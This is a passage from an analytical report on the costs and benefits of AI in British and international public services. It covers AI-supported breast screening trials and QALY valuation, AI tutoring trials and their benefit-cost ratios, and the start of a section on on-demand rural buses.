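The software, a commercial product called Transpara, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025), a study of its cost, reports that roughly a tenth of examinations get each score. In MASAI, two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. At those proportions, 100 examinations would need about 110 readings, 45% fewer than the 200 needed if two radiologists read every one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the actual fall as 44%.

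In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women (82 cancers), and the control group had 1.76 (93 cancers).

The trial found that screening with AI was not much worse than screening without it, a weaker result than the 12% reduction in interval cancers that news reports described. The researchers had defined "not much worse" in advance as an interval cancer rate no more than 20% higher. The data are compatible with a rate anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI narrowly met that standard. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time.

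The evidence on finding cancers at screening is stronger. Readers with AI found 338 cancers, 81% of those that came to light in their group by the end of the two-year follow-up. Readers without AI found 262, or 74%. The false-alarm rate was around 1.5% in both groups.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so it had 65 more cancers overall. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours. Some of the extra cancers must have been ones that would otherwise have been found at a later screening. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime, but she now has surgery for them. Detection rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts, which is mildly reassuring because doctors think the confined kind are more often overdiagnosed.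 Only later screening rounds can show how many of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

The MASAI trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists. It did not record race or ethnicity (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026), so its results cannot show whether the software missed more cancers in women from Somali families than in other women.

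### How a QALY is built and priced

The MASAI trial counted the cancers found through screening. To decide whether finding them is worth the money, economists have to express the benefit in a unit that also applies to other treatments, such as hip replacements and asthma inhalers. In Britain they use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY).

Patients fill in a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, everyday activities, pain and anxiety. Researchers then ask members of the public how bad each combination of answers would be. One method is to ask how many years of full health someone would accept in place of ten years in that state. If the answer is eight, the state scores 0.8. Full health scores 1 and death scores 0. Multiplying the score by the years spent in the state gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so a policy that gives two people one more year each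 at a score of 0.5 produces one QALY.

The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the evidence behind new regulations, lists some standard objections to quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) in *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options* (2025), including that they can undervalue treatment for disabled and older people. A woman whose arthritis lowers her health score to 0.6, where 1 is full health, gains 0.6 of a QALY from each extra year of life, so catching her cancer early counts for less than catching the same cancer in a healthier woman of her age.

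The government uses two monetary values for a QALY. NICE long used £20,000 to £30,000, which reflects the opportunity cost to other patients of spending from the NHS's fixed budget. HM Treasury uses £70,000, which reflects what people would be willing to pay. When health officials appraised raising the legal age for buying tobacco, they valued the health gains at £417 million using the Treasury's figure. At NICE's £20,000, the same gains would have been worth £119 million.

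Neither price is based on very strong evidence. *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that the Treasury's figure, then £60,000, came from a very small British survey in the 1990s. In the studies it reviewed, estimates of people's willingness to pay for a QALY ranged from £970 to £912,835.

NICE raised its cost-effectiveness threshold in 2026 for reasons that had little to do with new evidence on health. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reported that this was the first formal rise since NICE opened in 1999. The new range is £25,000 to £35,000, but NICE applies it only to technology appraisals, which mostly concern medicines. NICE proposed using it for all its guidance and was waiting for the government to decide whether it should cover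 other health technology. Screening software would therefore normally still be assessed against the old range.

### A model of AI in the NHS programme

In *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, Hill and Roadevin (2026) simulated the NHS programme with four ways of reading a mammogram: two human readers (the current practice), one human reader plus AI, two human readers plus AI, and AI alone.

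Each run of the simulation follows 100,000 imaginary women from their first invitation at 50 until they die. About 9% of them develop breast cancer between 50 and 74. For each of these women, the simulation draws an age at which she would notice symptoms and a period before that when a mammogram could show the tumour. If she attends screening during that period, the chance of finding the cancer depends on who or what reads the images. Cancers found at screening tend to be at an earlier stage, and the stage affects survival, treatment costs and quality of life. Hill and Roadevin ran the simulation 2,000 times, varying the inputs, and discounted both costs and health at 3.5% a year.

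The estimates of AI's accuracy come from ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm trial that reported in 2023 and used a different product, Lunit's Insight MMG. Two radiologists and the software all read the same women's images, so the researchers could count the cancers each combination would have found. Among 55,581 women, two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist plus AI found 261, two radiologists plus AI found 269, and AI alone found 246.

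The table compares each use of AI with current practice. The net benefit is the QALYs multiplied by £20,000, minus the extra cost.

| Way of reading | QALYs per woman invited | Cost per woman invited | Deaths avoided per 100,000 women | Net benefit per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | +0.00009 | −£159.55 | 10 | +£161.35 |
| One reader plus AI | +0.00019 | −£31.07 | 39 | +£34.87 |
| Two readers plus AI | +0.00023 | +£72.79 | 54 | −£68.19 |

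The health gains per woman are very small because most women never get breast cancer and many who do would survive anyway. The average gain is 47 minutes of full health, worth £1.80, with AI alone, and about two hours with two readers plus AI.

The health gain from AI alone in the simulation is fragile, and it is surprising because in Stockholm AI alone found slightly fewer cancers than two radiologists did. In the simulated NHS, it finds 4,698 cancers per 100,000 women at screening, against 4,621 for two human readers. The reversal may be because Hill and Roadevin applied the Swedish results separately to groups of women by age and breast density, and the British mix of those groups differs.

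### Where the £160 comes from

Nearly all the money saved by using AI alone is readers' pay. Hill and Roadevin put the staff cost of one reading at £25.11 and the cost of AI at £5.91 per screening, including the licence and the staff who look after the system. Replacing both readings with AI saves about £44 per screening. A woman who is invited seven times and attends 70% of the time has the equivalent of 3.7 screenings after discounting. The saving per woman is therefore about £163, close to the £159.55 in the results.

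The price of £25.11 per reading therefore matters a great deal, and it is about ten times what Lyth and colleagues used for Sweden. They assumed that a radiologist paid €79 an hour reads 29 examinations in that time, at €2.70 each. Hill and Roadevin started from a radiologist's salary of £113,962, with lower pay for radiographers (who also read mammograms), and adjusted for workload, temporary staff and the need to settle disagreements. Their figure equals a radiologist's whole salary divided by about 4,500 readings a year, although radiologists also do biopsies and run clinics. But two readings at that price for each of the 1.95 million mammograms in 2023–24 would cost £98 million, about half of what the programme spends, so the price is not impossible.

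If a human reading cost less than £3, using AI alone would save nothing on reading. Hill and Roadevin showed that their ranking stays the same when the cost of AI doubles. Using a Swedish price for human reading would be a harder test of that ranking.

In their Swedish model, Lyth and colleagues found that the cost of the AI licence cancelled out the saving on radiologists, but that AI gained 10.8 QALYs per 1,000 women, 57 times the gain that Hill and Roadevin found for one reader plus AI. Some of the gap arises because the Swedish model starts screening at 40, repeats it every two years and assumes that every woman attends. Much of the rest probably comes from the assumption that every extra cancer found at screening meant one fewer interval cancer, which nearly halved the interval cancers in the model. Lyth and colleagues had only MASAI's interim results. The final results showed 76 extra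 cancers at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, so their estimate of the QALY gain is almost certainly too high.

*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) modelled another product, which found more cancers than two radiologists. But using the AI alone more than doubled the false positives and cost S$1.35 million more per 10,000 women than double reading. Pairing it with one radiologist saved money.

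### Ranking by money and ranking by deaths

AI alone ranks first by net benefit and two readers plus AI ranks last, but the order is reversed when the options are ranked by deaths avoided. Choosing AI alone over two readers plus AI would mean accepting 44 more deaths from breast cancer per 100,000 women to save £23.2 million.

The defence is that the £23.2 million saved can treat other patients. If the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for £20,000, the money buys about 1,160 QALYs, while the women being screened lose 14. The patients who gain are on other waiting lists and will never know that a decision about mammograms helped them. The 44 women are also anonymous, because nobody can tell in advance whose cancer the extra readers would have caught. An official who protects only the women in the screening programme treats the others as if they mattered less.

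This is convincing only if the financial saving is real. As with Copilot, the saving is mostly staff time, and its value depends on what staff do with it. The time is more likely to be useful here than in a policy team, because Britain has 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs and about a quarter of breast radiologists are likely to retire within five years. The shortage also makes it harder to decide what AI should be compared with. Hill and Roadevin compared it with a service in which two people read every image, which some screening units may soon be unable to provide.

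Using one reader plus AI avoids much of the conflict. It saves money and prevents 39 deaths, and a person still looks at every image. Compared with AI alone, it costs £12.8 million more per 100,000 women and prevents 29 more deaths.

Raising the monetary value of a QALY does not change the ranking. The table shows the net benefit per woman invited when a QALY is valued at the bottom of NICE's old range, at both ends of its new range, and at the Treasury's figure.

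| Way of reading | £20,000 | £25,000 | £35,000 | £70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | +£161.35 | +£161.80 | +£162.70 | +£165.85 |
| One reader plus AI | +£34.87 | +£35.82 | +£37.72 | +£44.37 |
| Two readers plus AI | −£68.19 | −£67.04 | −£64.74 | −£56.69 |

Using AI alongside two readers would break even with current practice only if a QALY were valued at about £317,000. That is more than the maximum of £300,000 that NICE allows for treatments of ultra-rare diseases.

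### Why 54 deaths avoided make only 23 QALYs

Using AI alongside two readers gains 23 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) and avoids 54 deaths per 100,000 women. That is 0.43 QALYs per death avoided, or about five months of full health, whereas most people would expect a woman saved from breast cancer to gain years.

Discounting explains part of the gap. A hypothetical woman who would have died of breast cancer at 75 but instead dies of something else at 85, with a quality of life of 0.8 in between, gains 8 QALYs. The simulation starts when she is 50, so those years lie 25 to 35 years ahead, and discounting at 3.5% reduces the gain to 2.9 QALYs. If all 54 women were like her, the total gain would be 157 QALYs, nearly seven times what Hill and Roadevin found.

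The rest must come from how the simulation works. It assigns each woman an age of death from other causes, and some of those who escape breast cancer reach that age soon afterwards. Earlier detection also means that a woman spends longer as a cancer patient, and the simulation lowers her quality of life from the day of diagnosis. It also deducts a little for each false alarm. The published article reports only the total, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributes, or whether 0.43 is reasonable.

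The number of QALYs assumed per death affects whether two readers plus AI is judged good value. At 2.9 QALYs per death, it would cost about £46,000 per QALY compared with current practice, which is more than NICE would accept but acceptable at the value the Treasury places on a QALY. One reader plus AI would still be better value, because it achieves most of the same gain and saves money.

### Comparison with the value of a road death

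The Department for Transport values preventing one road death at £1.75 million in 2010 prices. The figure reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying, and it includes lost output and medical costs. The government raises it each year with inflation and real incomes, according to a Treasury answer to an MP reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Roads* (2024).

Compared with current practice, two readers plus AI costs £7.3 million more per 100,000 women and avoids 54 more deaths, or about £135,000 per death avoided. Compared with AI alone, it costs £528,000 for each further death avoided. Both figures are well below the £1.75 million value used for preventing a road death, so an official who applied that value would choose two readers plus AI, even though it ranks last by net benefit.

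The comparison is rough, partly because it discounts the costs but not the deaths. If the deaths occur 25 years after the first invitation on average, discounting them too raises the two figures to about £319,000 and £1.25 million. People killed on the roads are also younger on average than women who die of breast cancer, so they lose more years of life. The department does not treat its value as a cut-off, and ministers weigh the whole business case.

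Even so, the two official methods produce very different values. At £70,000 per QALY, £1.75 million per road death is equivalent to 25 QALYs, compared with 0.43 QALYs per breast cancer death in the simulation. Age and delay justify some of this difference, but probably not a factor of nearly 60. Chilton and colleagues recommended deriving both monetary values from a single new survey, which would make them consistent but would not establish how many years a woman gains when screening saves her life.

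### Harms outside the estimate

Hill and Roadevin's 95% interval for the health gain from AI alone runs from 77 QALYs lost per 100,000 women to 94 gained. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 40% chance that AI alone would leave women slightly less healthy than they are now. In the same analysis, AI alone still has a 100% probability of being the most cost-effective option at £20,000 per QALY, because it saves so much on readers. It would remain more cost-effective than current practice unless the average woman lost nearly three days of full health, about ten times the largest loss in the interval. A minister who announced the 100% probability without mentioning the 40% chance of worse health would mislead most listeners.

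Overdiagnosis could cancel out the small gains from the other options too. In the simulation, AI can find a cancer sooner but never finds one that would have stayed hidden for life, so 8,941 women per 100,000 get a first diagnosis of breast cancer however the images are read. But some of the 65 extra cancers found in MASAI may have been overdiagnosed. If one in five was, about 120 women per 100,000 would be treated unnecessarily over a lifetime of NHS invitations. If each lost two or three months of full health to surgery and worry, that would offset the 19 QALYs gained by using one reader plus AI.

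Hill and Roadevin also assumed that AI would not change how many women attend. In studies they cite, breast cancer deaths were 21% to 38% lower among women who went to screening. On those figures, a lasting fall in attendance of one to three percentage points would offset the ten deaths avoided by using AI alone. Nobody knows whether women would stay away from a service in which no person looks at their images, but the fall needed is small enough to be a concern.

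### The EDITH trial

The NHS is now testing AI on its own patients in the EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), which plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 UK screening centres. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported a planned start in April 2025. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), marked it as recruiting in November 2025 but gave 1 May 2026 as the date for the first woman to join, more than a year after the planned start. Recruitment is due to end in November 2028.

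The trial team randomises clinic days, so all women screened at a centre on the same day have their images read the same way. On some days two people read the images as usual. On others, AI either replaces the second reader or sorts images into those read by one person and those read by two, much as in MASAI. Women can opt out, and the team will record any reasons they give, which should provide some of the missing evidence on trust. At least one person reads every image, so EDITH won't test AI alone, the option with the highest net benefit in Hill and Roadevin's model.

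To succeed, AI has to find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women without recalling more than two extra women per 1,000 for further tests. The team will also measure the cost to the NHS, which should help settle how much a reading costs.

EDITH will report results by age and breast density and, unlike MASAI, by ethnicity and socioeconomic status. It will also estimate cost-effectiveness for each of these groups. That should give officials some evidence for the part of HM Treasury's summary table that covers different groups, which has had to stay almost empty for AI in breast screening.

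Results for small groups will still be hard to judge. If an ethnic group makes up 5% of the women, each arm of the trial will include about 11,000 of them. One extra cancer per 1,000 would then be 11 women, a difference that is hard to tell from chance. A second study within EDITH should give clearer results, because it will run the competing AI systems on mammograms from the main trial and compare their accuracy for each group.

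The first main results will cover cancers found and women recalled. Results on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, will take until at least the end of 2031, because the last women join in late 2028 and the NHS screens every three years.

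## AI tutoring in state schools

In June and July 2024, several hundred pupils in Benin City, Nigeria, most of them about 15, stayed after school twice a week to practise English with a chatbot. They used Microsoft's free Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and worked in pairs at shared computers for twelve 90-minute sessions. A teacher started each session with a prompt instructing the chatbot to explain and ask questions rather than give answers, then walked round the room to keep the pairs on task.

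World Bank researchers ran the sessions as a randomised trial in nine state schools. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports that 657 pupils who had asked to join won a place by lottery, while another 671 who had asked went only to their normal lessons. At the end, the pupils with places scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English. A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are, and a gain of 0.24 would move a pupil from 50th place in a group of 100 to about 41st. The pupils with places scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the whole test, but that test included questions about AI and computers, which the other pupils had not been studying.

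The programme cost $48 a pupil, which covered lesson materials, staff and wear on the computers but not electricity or school buildings. De Simone and colleagues estimated the benefits at 161 to 260 times the cost. This very high ratio comes from a series of conversions that education economists have borrowed partly from health.

### From a test score to a lifetime's wages

Health economists can convert the benefit of finding a cancer early into quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and QALYs into pounds. Schools have no official equivalent. Evans and Yuan (2019) proposed a unit in *Equivalent Years of Schooling* because a finance minister would struggle to use a result reported as "0.2 standard deviations". A World Bank blog post about the paper cited the disability-adjusted life year, a measure related to the QALY that newspapers readily report, as an enviable example.

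Equivalent years of schooling express a learning gain as the time pupils would normally need to make it. Evans and Yuan compared the reading scores of adults in Bolivia, Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and Vietnam who had spent different numbers of years at school. Scores were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher for each extra year, so one standard deviation corresponds to 4.7 to 6.8 years. De Simone and colleagues used a rate of about 6.5 years per standard deviation, which converts the gain of 0.24 standard deviations from 18 hours with a chatbot into roughly 1.5 years of schooling.

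This gain seems so large partly because pupils in those five countries learn so little in a normal year. Evans and Yuan estimated that pupils in Finland or Texas gain about 0.3 standard deviations in a year of school, and at that rate the Benin City gain would equal 0.8 of a year.

Learning-adjusted years of schooling deal with this by expressing gains as years in a top-performing school system. On this scale the English gain was 0.3 years, which implies that pupils in the top system learn 0.8 standard deviations a year. That is far more than the 0.3 standard deviations for Finland, partly because the two methods scale test scores differently. De Simone and colleagues also give an upper figure of 0.9 years, which counts the 0.3 years once for each of the three years that pupils had left at school. This would make sense if pupils made a new gain every year, but if a single gain merely lasts,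 it seems to count that gain three times. A critique from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, objects to the unit more generally because it applies one exchange rate between learning and schooling to every country, although the returns to both vary hugely.

The money calculation uses neither kind of year. It starts again from the test score:

1. Kenyan adults whose reading score is one standard deviation higher earn about 59% more. De Simone and colleagues had no such figure for Nigeria, so they borrowed Kenya's, and 59% of 0.24 gives a wage gain of 14%.
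2. They estimated average earnings as Nigeria's income per head, $6,020, multiplied by the share of national income that goes to workers. Two sources put that share at 46.5% and 74.8%, so a 14% rise is worth $392 or $630 a year.
3. They assumed that each pupil would earn this extra amount for 40 years from the age of 20. Discounted at 3% a year, it comes to between $7,767 and $12,517 today.
4. Dividing by $48 gives the ratio of 161 to 260.

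### How well the chain holds

The researchers tested the pupils within a day or so of the last session, but the calculation assumes that what they had learned would raise their pay until they were 60. Evans and Yuan call it "a strong assumption" that gains last. In one review they cite, evaluators followed pupils for only 13 months on average. In other studies that measured effects over time, some gains lasted, while others shrank or disappeared.

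Learning gains may be more likely to fade when AI does the pupil's thinking. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, half of them with AI. The AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, when nobody had AI. Students who had used it mainly to explain things kept an advantage. The few who had it draft their essays handed in better essays that day, but wrote no better than anyone else a week later.

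The Benin City pupils also got 18 more hours of supervised English than the control group. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra time alone explains the gain, since tutoring by people achieves little unless the groups are very small. Their argument is reasonable, but a trial that gave the control group the same 18 hours with a teacher and a textbook would settle the question. They suggest something similar for future research.

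Of the pupils with a place, 64% sat the final test, compared with 50% of those without. If the keener pupils were the ones who turned up, the two groups were no longer alike. The researchers recalculated the English result under different assumptions about who was missing and got 0.19 to 0.24, so absence probably doesn't explain it. Idia College, which supplied a third of the sample, matters more. When the researchers left it out, the overall gain fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with a margin of error that just included zero. Leaving out any other school kept the gain at 0.29 or above. De Simone and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less certain and is no reason for it to halve.

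The 59% estimate from Kenya is less reliable than it looks. Evans and Yuan adjusted for age and sex but not for family background, and people who read well often had better-off parents. They also included people without paid work, assigning them a wage of $0.00001 a week so that they could take logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, that is very far from a real wage of, say, $50. If better readers were just four percentage points more likely to have paid work, and earned no more than other workers, the method would still give a wage gain of about 59%, even though their average income would be only about 5% higher.

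The calculation has two other errors, which more or less cancel out. It measures benefits in dollars adjusted for Nigeria's low prices but costs in ordinary dollars, at 1,400 naira each. This inflates the ratio of benefits to costs, because Nigerian income per head is only about a third as large in ordinary dollars. The calculation also uses income per head, which spreads workers' earnings over everyone, including children. Earnings per worker would be roughly twice as high, so this lowers the ratio.

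Even so, the sessions may well have been worth $48. The estimated benefits were 161 times the cost, so even 1% of them would cover it. But the method produces a large ratio for almost any cheap programme that raises scores. Evans and Yuan calculated a ratio of 1,957 for a programme in Madagascar that spent 40 cents a pupil telling families how much educated people earn.

The Benin City programme produced 0.6 to 1.9 learning-adjusted years of schooling per $100, less than some other uses of an education budget. *How to Improve Education Outcomes Most Efficiently* (2023), a review of education programmes, reports three to four years per $100 for the best Indian schemes in which children are taught, mostly by people, according to what they can already do rather than by age.

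### Longer and larger trials

The Benin City researchers also predicted that running the sessions for a whole school year would produce gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, assuming that each day added as much as the last. Tutoring by people, one of the most effective things schools can offer, produces average gains of about 0.3.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial of year-long AI tutoring in ordinary conditions, run in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. In each school, the trial randomly assigned one or two of the three year groups to use Khan Academy, a maths practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Pupils used it in the daily sessions that the district already ran for those behind in maths. The other year groups kept their usual sessions, often with other practice software, so nobody got extra teaching time.

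The year groups with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 standard deviations a year, including about 0.08 in the second year. The first-year gain was too small to distinguish from zero. These averages include pupils who had caught up and left the sessions. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 for a pupil who stayed in the sessions throughout the second year.

The study found little sign that the AI tutor, Khanmigo, was itself responsible for pupils' gains, since they gained about as much per hour as other research has found for Khan Academy without AI. In the second year, 96% of pupils messaged Khanmigo at least once. But the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts, or remarks like "idk". Khan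 Academy has since redesigned the tutor to start up by itself.

The gain in Sierra Leone was much larger. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by researchers from Google and its partner Fab AI, describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools. Half of the maths classes, chosen at random, spent two of their four weekly lessons using Gemini, Google's chatbot, for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs. The AI lessons replaced ordinary ones, so extra teaching time cannot explain the gain. The AI classes gained 0.26 standard deviations in maths, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils in grade 8 gained about 0.35, while those in grade 7 did slightly worse than the control group.

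Google has an interest in the result, but it registered its plan in advance and paid an outside firm to write and mark the tests. In a Google DeepMind post, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) described the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That range matches Evans and Yuan's rate, which they based on adults' reading rather than children's maths.

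The difference between Tennessee and Sierra Leone probably has more to do with how the lessons were run than with the software. In Sierra Leone, teachers wrote the opening prompts, put pupils in pairs and led a class discussion afterwards, and a monitor at each school kept the tablets charged. For most of the Tennessee trial, struggling twelve-year-olds had to click an icon to open Khanmigo and ask it for help themselves. Adults with a strong reason to learn seem to do better than children when using a chatbot alone. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors for people preparing for the GRE, an American postgraduate admissions test, and found that they learned equally well from both.

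A trial in England tested Maths-Whizz, which uses an older kind of AI to adapt its exercises to each child. Schools asked pupils aged 6 to 10 to use it for 45 to 60 minutes a week on top of normal maths. The trial covered 63 schools and 10,369 pupils, and *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) found that the program added one month of progress.

The Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that commissioned the trial, normally counts a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations as one month of learning, so this is about the same size as the gain in Tennessee. At Evans and Yuan's rate, the same gain would count as four to seven months. The number of "months of learning" a product is said to add therefore depends on the conversion rate used.

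### The ratio with a smaller gain

The table below illustrates how the Benin City ratio changes with different gains and costs, keeping the Nigerian wages and the Kenyan 59%. It is not an estimate for any real programme. The second row assumes that, without Idia College, the English gain would shrink in the same proportion as the overall gain. The third row uses the Tennessee gain, which took a whole year, so it also uses the $124 a pupil that De Simone and colleagues estimate for running their sessions all year.

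| Assumptions (illustration) | Gain (standard deviations) | Cost per pupil | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.24 | $48 | 161 to 260 |
| Without the largest school | 0.12 | $48 | 81 to 131 |
| Tennessee-sized gain, year-long programme | 0.06 | $124 | 16 to 25 |
| The same, if a tenth of the gain lasts into working life | 0.006 | $124 | 1.6 to 2.5 |

A ratio of 16 would still be very good by any finance ministry's standards. Under the assumptions in the last row, which are no more extreme than assuming that the whole gain lasts for 45 years, the programme is worth running but has to compete with others.

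Ministries can compare tutoring programmes without wage figures by calculating what each spends per pupil to raise scores by a tenth of a standard deviation. Tutoring software did this for about $20 in Benin City and about $25 in Tennessee. The Tennessee figure counts only the $15 yearly licence, because the district was already paying for the staff and the sessions. Human tutoring costs several thousand dollars a year for a gain of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, or roughly $1,000 per tenth. Oreopoulos and Low stress that human tutors still teach each child far more, so the software suits districts that cannot afford tutors for everyone, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the tutors they have.

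### Who gains

In Sierra Leone, pupils who started ahead in maths gained more from Gemini, about 0.2 more for each standard deviation by which they were ahead. A pupil who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and one who started the same distance below average about 0.05. Stronger pupils also gained more in Benin City, as did those from better-off homes. De Simone and colleagues suggest that many of the poorer pupils were using a computer for almost the first time.

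Among the Tennessee pupils, who were all behind to begin with, Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences by background or earlier scores, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out moderate ones. With Maths-Whizz, by contrast, pupils on free school meals, the usual marker of low family income in England, made two extra months of progress, compared with one for pupils overall.

One possible explanation is that a chatbot helps children more if they can put their confusion into words, while a program that picks the next exercise doesn't require this skill. Four trials in four very different school systems cannot establish this, but it would be inexpensive to test.

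The evidence on whether girls or boys gain more is mixed. In Benin City, girls gained much more than boys, whose estimated gain was about zero, but the result depends heavily on one girls' school that had been doing badly. In Sierra Leone, the difference was small and uncertain. In interim figures from Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?*, boys were 2.09 percentage points ahead of girls in schools without an AI tool for teachers and 1.26 points ahead in schools with one. The sample was small and selective, so these figures could easily change.

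England is planning AI tutoring for poorer pupils. *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, a Schools Week article (Chantler-Hicks, 2026), reports that the Department for Education wants companies and teachers to develop tools together, test them in secondary schools, and offer them to all schools by the end of 2027. The department says the tools could give up to 450,000 pupils on free school meals in years 9 to 11, aged 13 to 16, one-to-one support each year. Disadvantaged pupils need more help. In 2024–25, 25.6% of them got a strong pass in both English and maths at GCSE, the exams taken at 16, compared with 52.8% of other pupils.

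The department supported the plan with research showing that one-to-one tuition by human tutors adds about five months of progress. Becky Francis, who runs the Education Endowment Foundation, said the evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy".

If England's tools work about as well as Maths-Whizz or Khanmigo, they will add a month or two of learning. That would still be good value, since licences for 450,000 pupils would cost about $7 million a year at the Tennessee price. But it would do little to close a gap of 27 percentage points. The gap could widen if the tools have similar effects to the chatbots in Benin City and Sierra Leone and schools also give them to better-off classmates.

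The most favourable evidence for the plan comes from Maths-Whizz, but its pupils were in primary school and its software did not depend on conversation. The Tennessee pupils, who were older and already behind, are closer to those the department has in mind, and most of them rarely asked for help. The department could use its trials to compare a tutor that waits for questions with one that steps in after a mistake, and report results separately for pupils on free school meals and those with the lowest earlier marks. Teachers can run such trials themselves. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes teacher-led randomised trials of Medly, an AI tutoring platform, in GCSE biology, chemistry and physics. The method is meant to be quick enough to keep up with frequent software changes.

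### What wages cannot record

An appraisal that values schooling only by pupils' future wages gives no value to teaching children who will never have a paid job, including some severely disabled children and many girls in places where women work unpaid at home. The Benin City calculation avoids this by giving every pupil the same average wage. An appraiser who tried to refine it by using separate wages for men and women would probably value the girls' gains below the boys', even though the girls gained more.

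Every child has a right to education, and that right is closer to a guaranteed minimum than to an average. A school can raise its average score by teaching its best pupils more while doing nothing for those who cannot read. A better measure for this purpose is the share of pupils still below a basic level in reading or arithmetic, with and without the tutor. Officials would also need to count the pupils who cannot use the tutor, such as those in the Benin City schools that have no computer lab, or a blind pupil whose screen reader does not work with the chat window.

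Trials can measure pupils' confidence with a few survey questions, which cost almost nothing to add. Aston and colleagues surveyed the Maths-Whizz pupils and found that they enjoyed maths slightly more and were slightly more confident that they could do it. Confidence also matters for later choices, because a girl who thinks she is bad at maths may drop it at 16 whatever her marks. Researchers could also record which subjects pupils later choose.

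The effects of schooling on citizenship take longer to measure. Schools are supposed to turn out adults who can follow an argument about taxes and notice when someone is lying to them, and researchers can't observe that in six weeks. But when places are assigned by lottery, the children who get one and those who don't form similar groups, and researchers who keep in touch with both can compare them years later on things like voting or volunteering. Some effects may show up earlier. Although the Benin City trial was about English, its test included questions about AI. Teachers had warned the pupils that chatbots make things up, and a fifteen-year-old who remembers this has learned something useful as a citizen.

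AI tutoring could increase or reduce the attention pupils get from adults. Teachers in Sierra Leone said that they lectured less and spent more of the lesson going from pair to pair, which should mean more individual attention. In a hard-pressed English school, an AI tutor might replace small-group sessions with a teaching assistant, who might also notice when a pupil has stopped eating lunch. The Department for Education has promised that the tools will complement face-to-face teaching, not replace it. Schools could check this by having an observer record how many minutes of adult attention each pupil in a sample gets in a week. They would need to start before the tools arrive to have a baseline for comparison.

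## On-demand buses and automated vehicles for people without cars

In parts of rural England, teenagers without a lift struggle to reach college and older people struggle to reach hospital, because village buses lost money and councils stopped paying for them. Since 2021 the government has funded minibuses as a partial replacement. They have no fixed route or timetable, and passengers book them by app or phone.

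The Rural Mobility Fund gave £19.4 million to 15 English councils to try on-demand buses, known as demand responsive transport. *Rural Mobility Fund Phase 1 Evaluation* (Chatterjee, Beyazit and Shergold, 2025), written for the Department for Transport, covers 18 schemes up to September 2024. Each had one to six minibuses with 12 to 16 seats. Nearly all the schemes pick passengers up at bus stops or "virtual stops", such as a street corner, rather than at their doors.

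### How the software fills a minibus

A passenger asks to travel between two stops at a certain time, and the software has to find a minibus that can fit her in. Hampshire County Council's *How to set up a Dynamic Demand-Responsive Transport (DDRT) service* describes this as matching demand with available vehicles in real time. Suppliers keep their exact methods private, but a standard method is insertion. The software tries the new pick-up and drop-off at every point in each minibus's list of planned stops. It rejects any plan that would overfill the vehicle or make another passenger later than promised, and chooses the remaining plan that adds the least driving. A minibus with four planned stops has 15 ways to fit in one more trip, so five such minibuses have 75. If none works, the app offers another time or turns the request down.

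Planning routes for on-demand buses is AI only in a broad sense. Searching through possible plans is one of the oldest parts of AI research, but operations researchers have used similar mathematics to route lorries since the 1950s, and the method doesn't need to learn from data. Some suppliers add machine learning to predict traffic or future requests.

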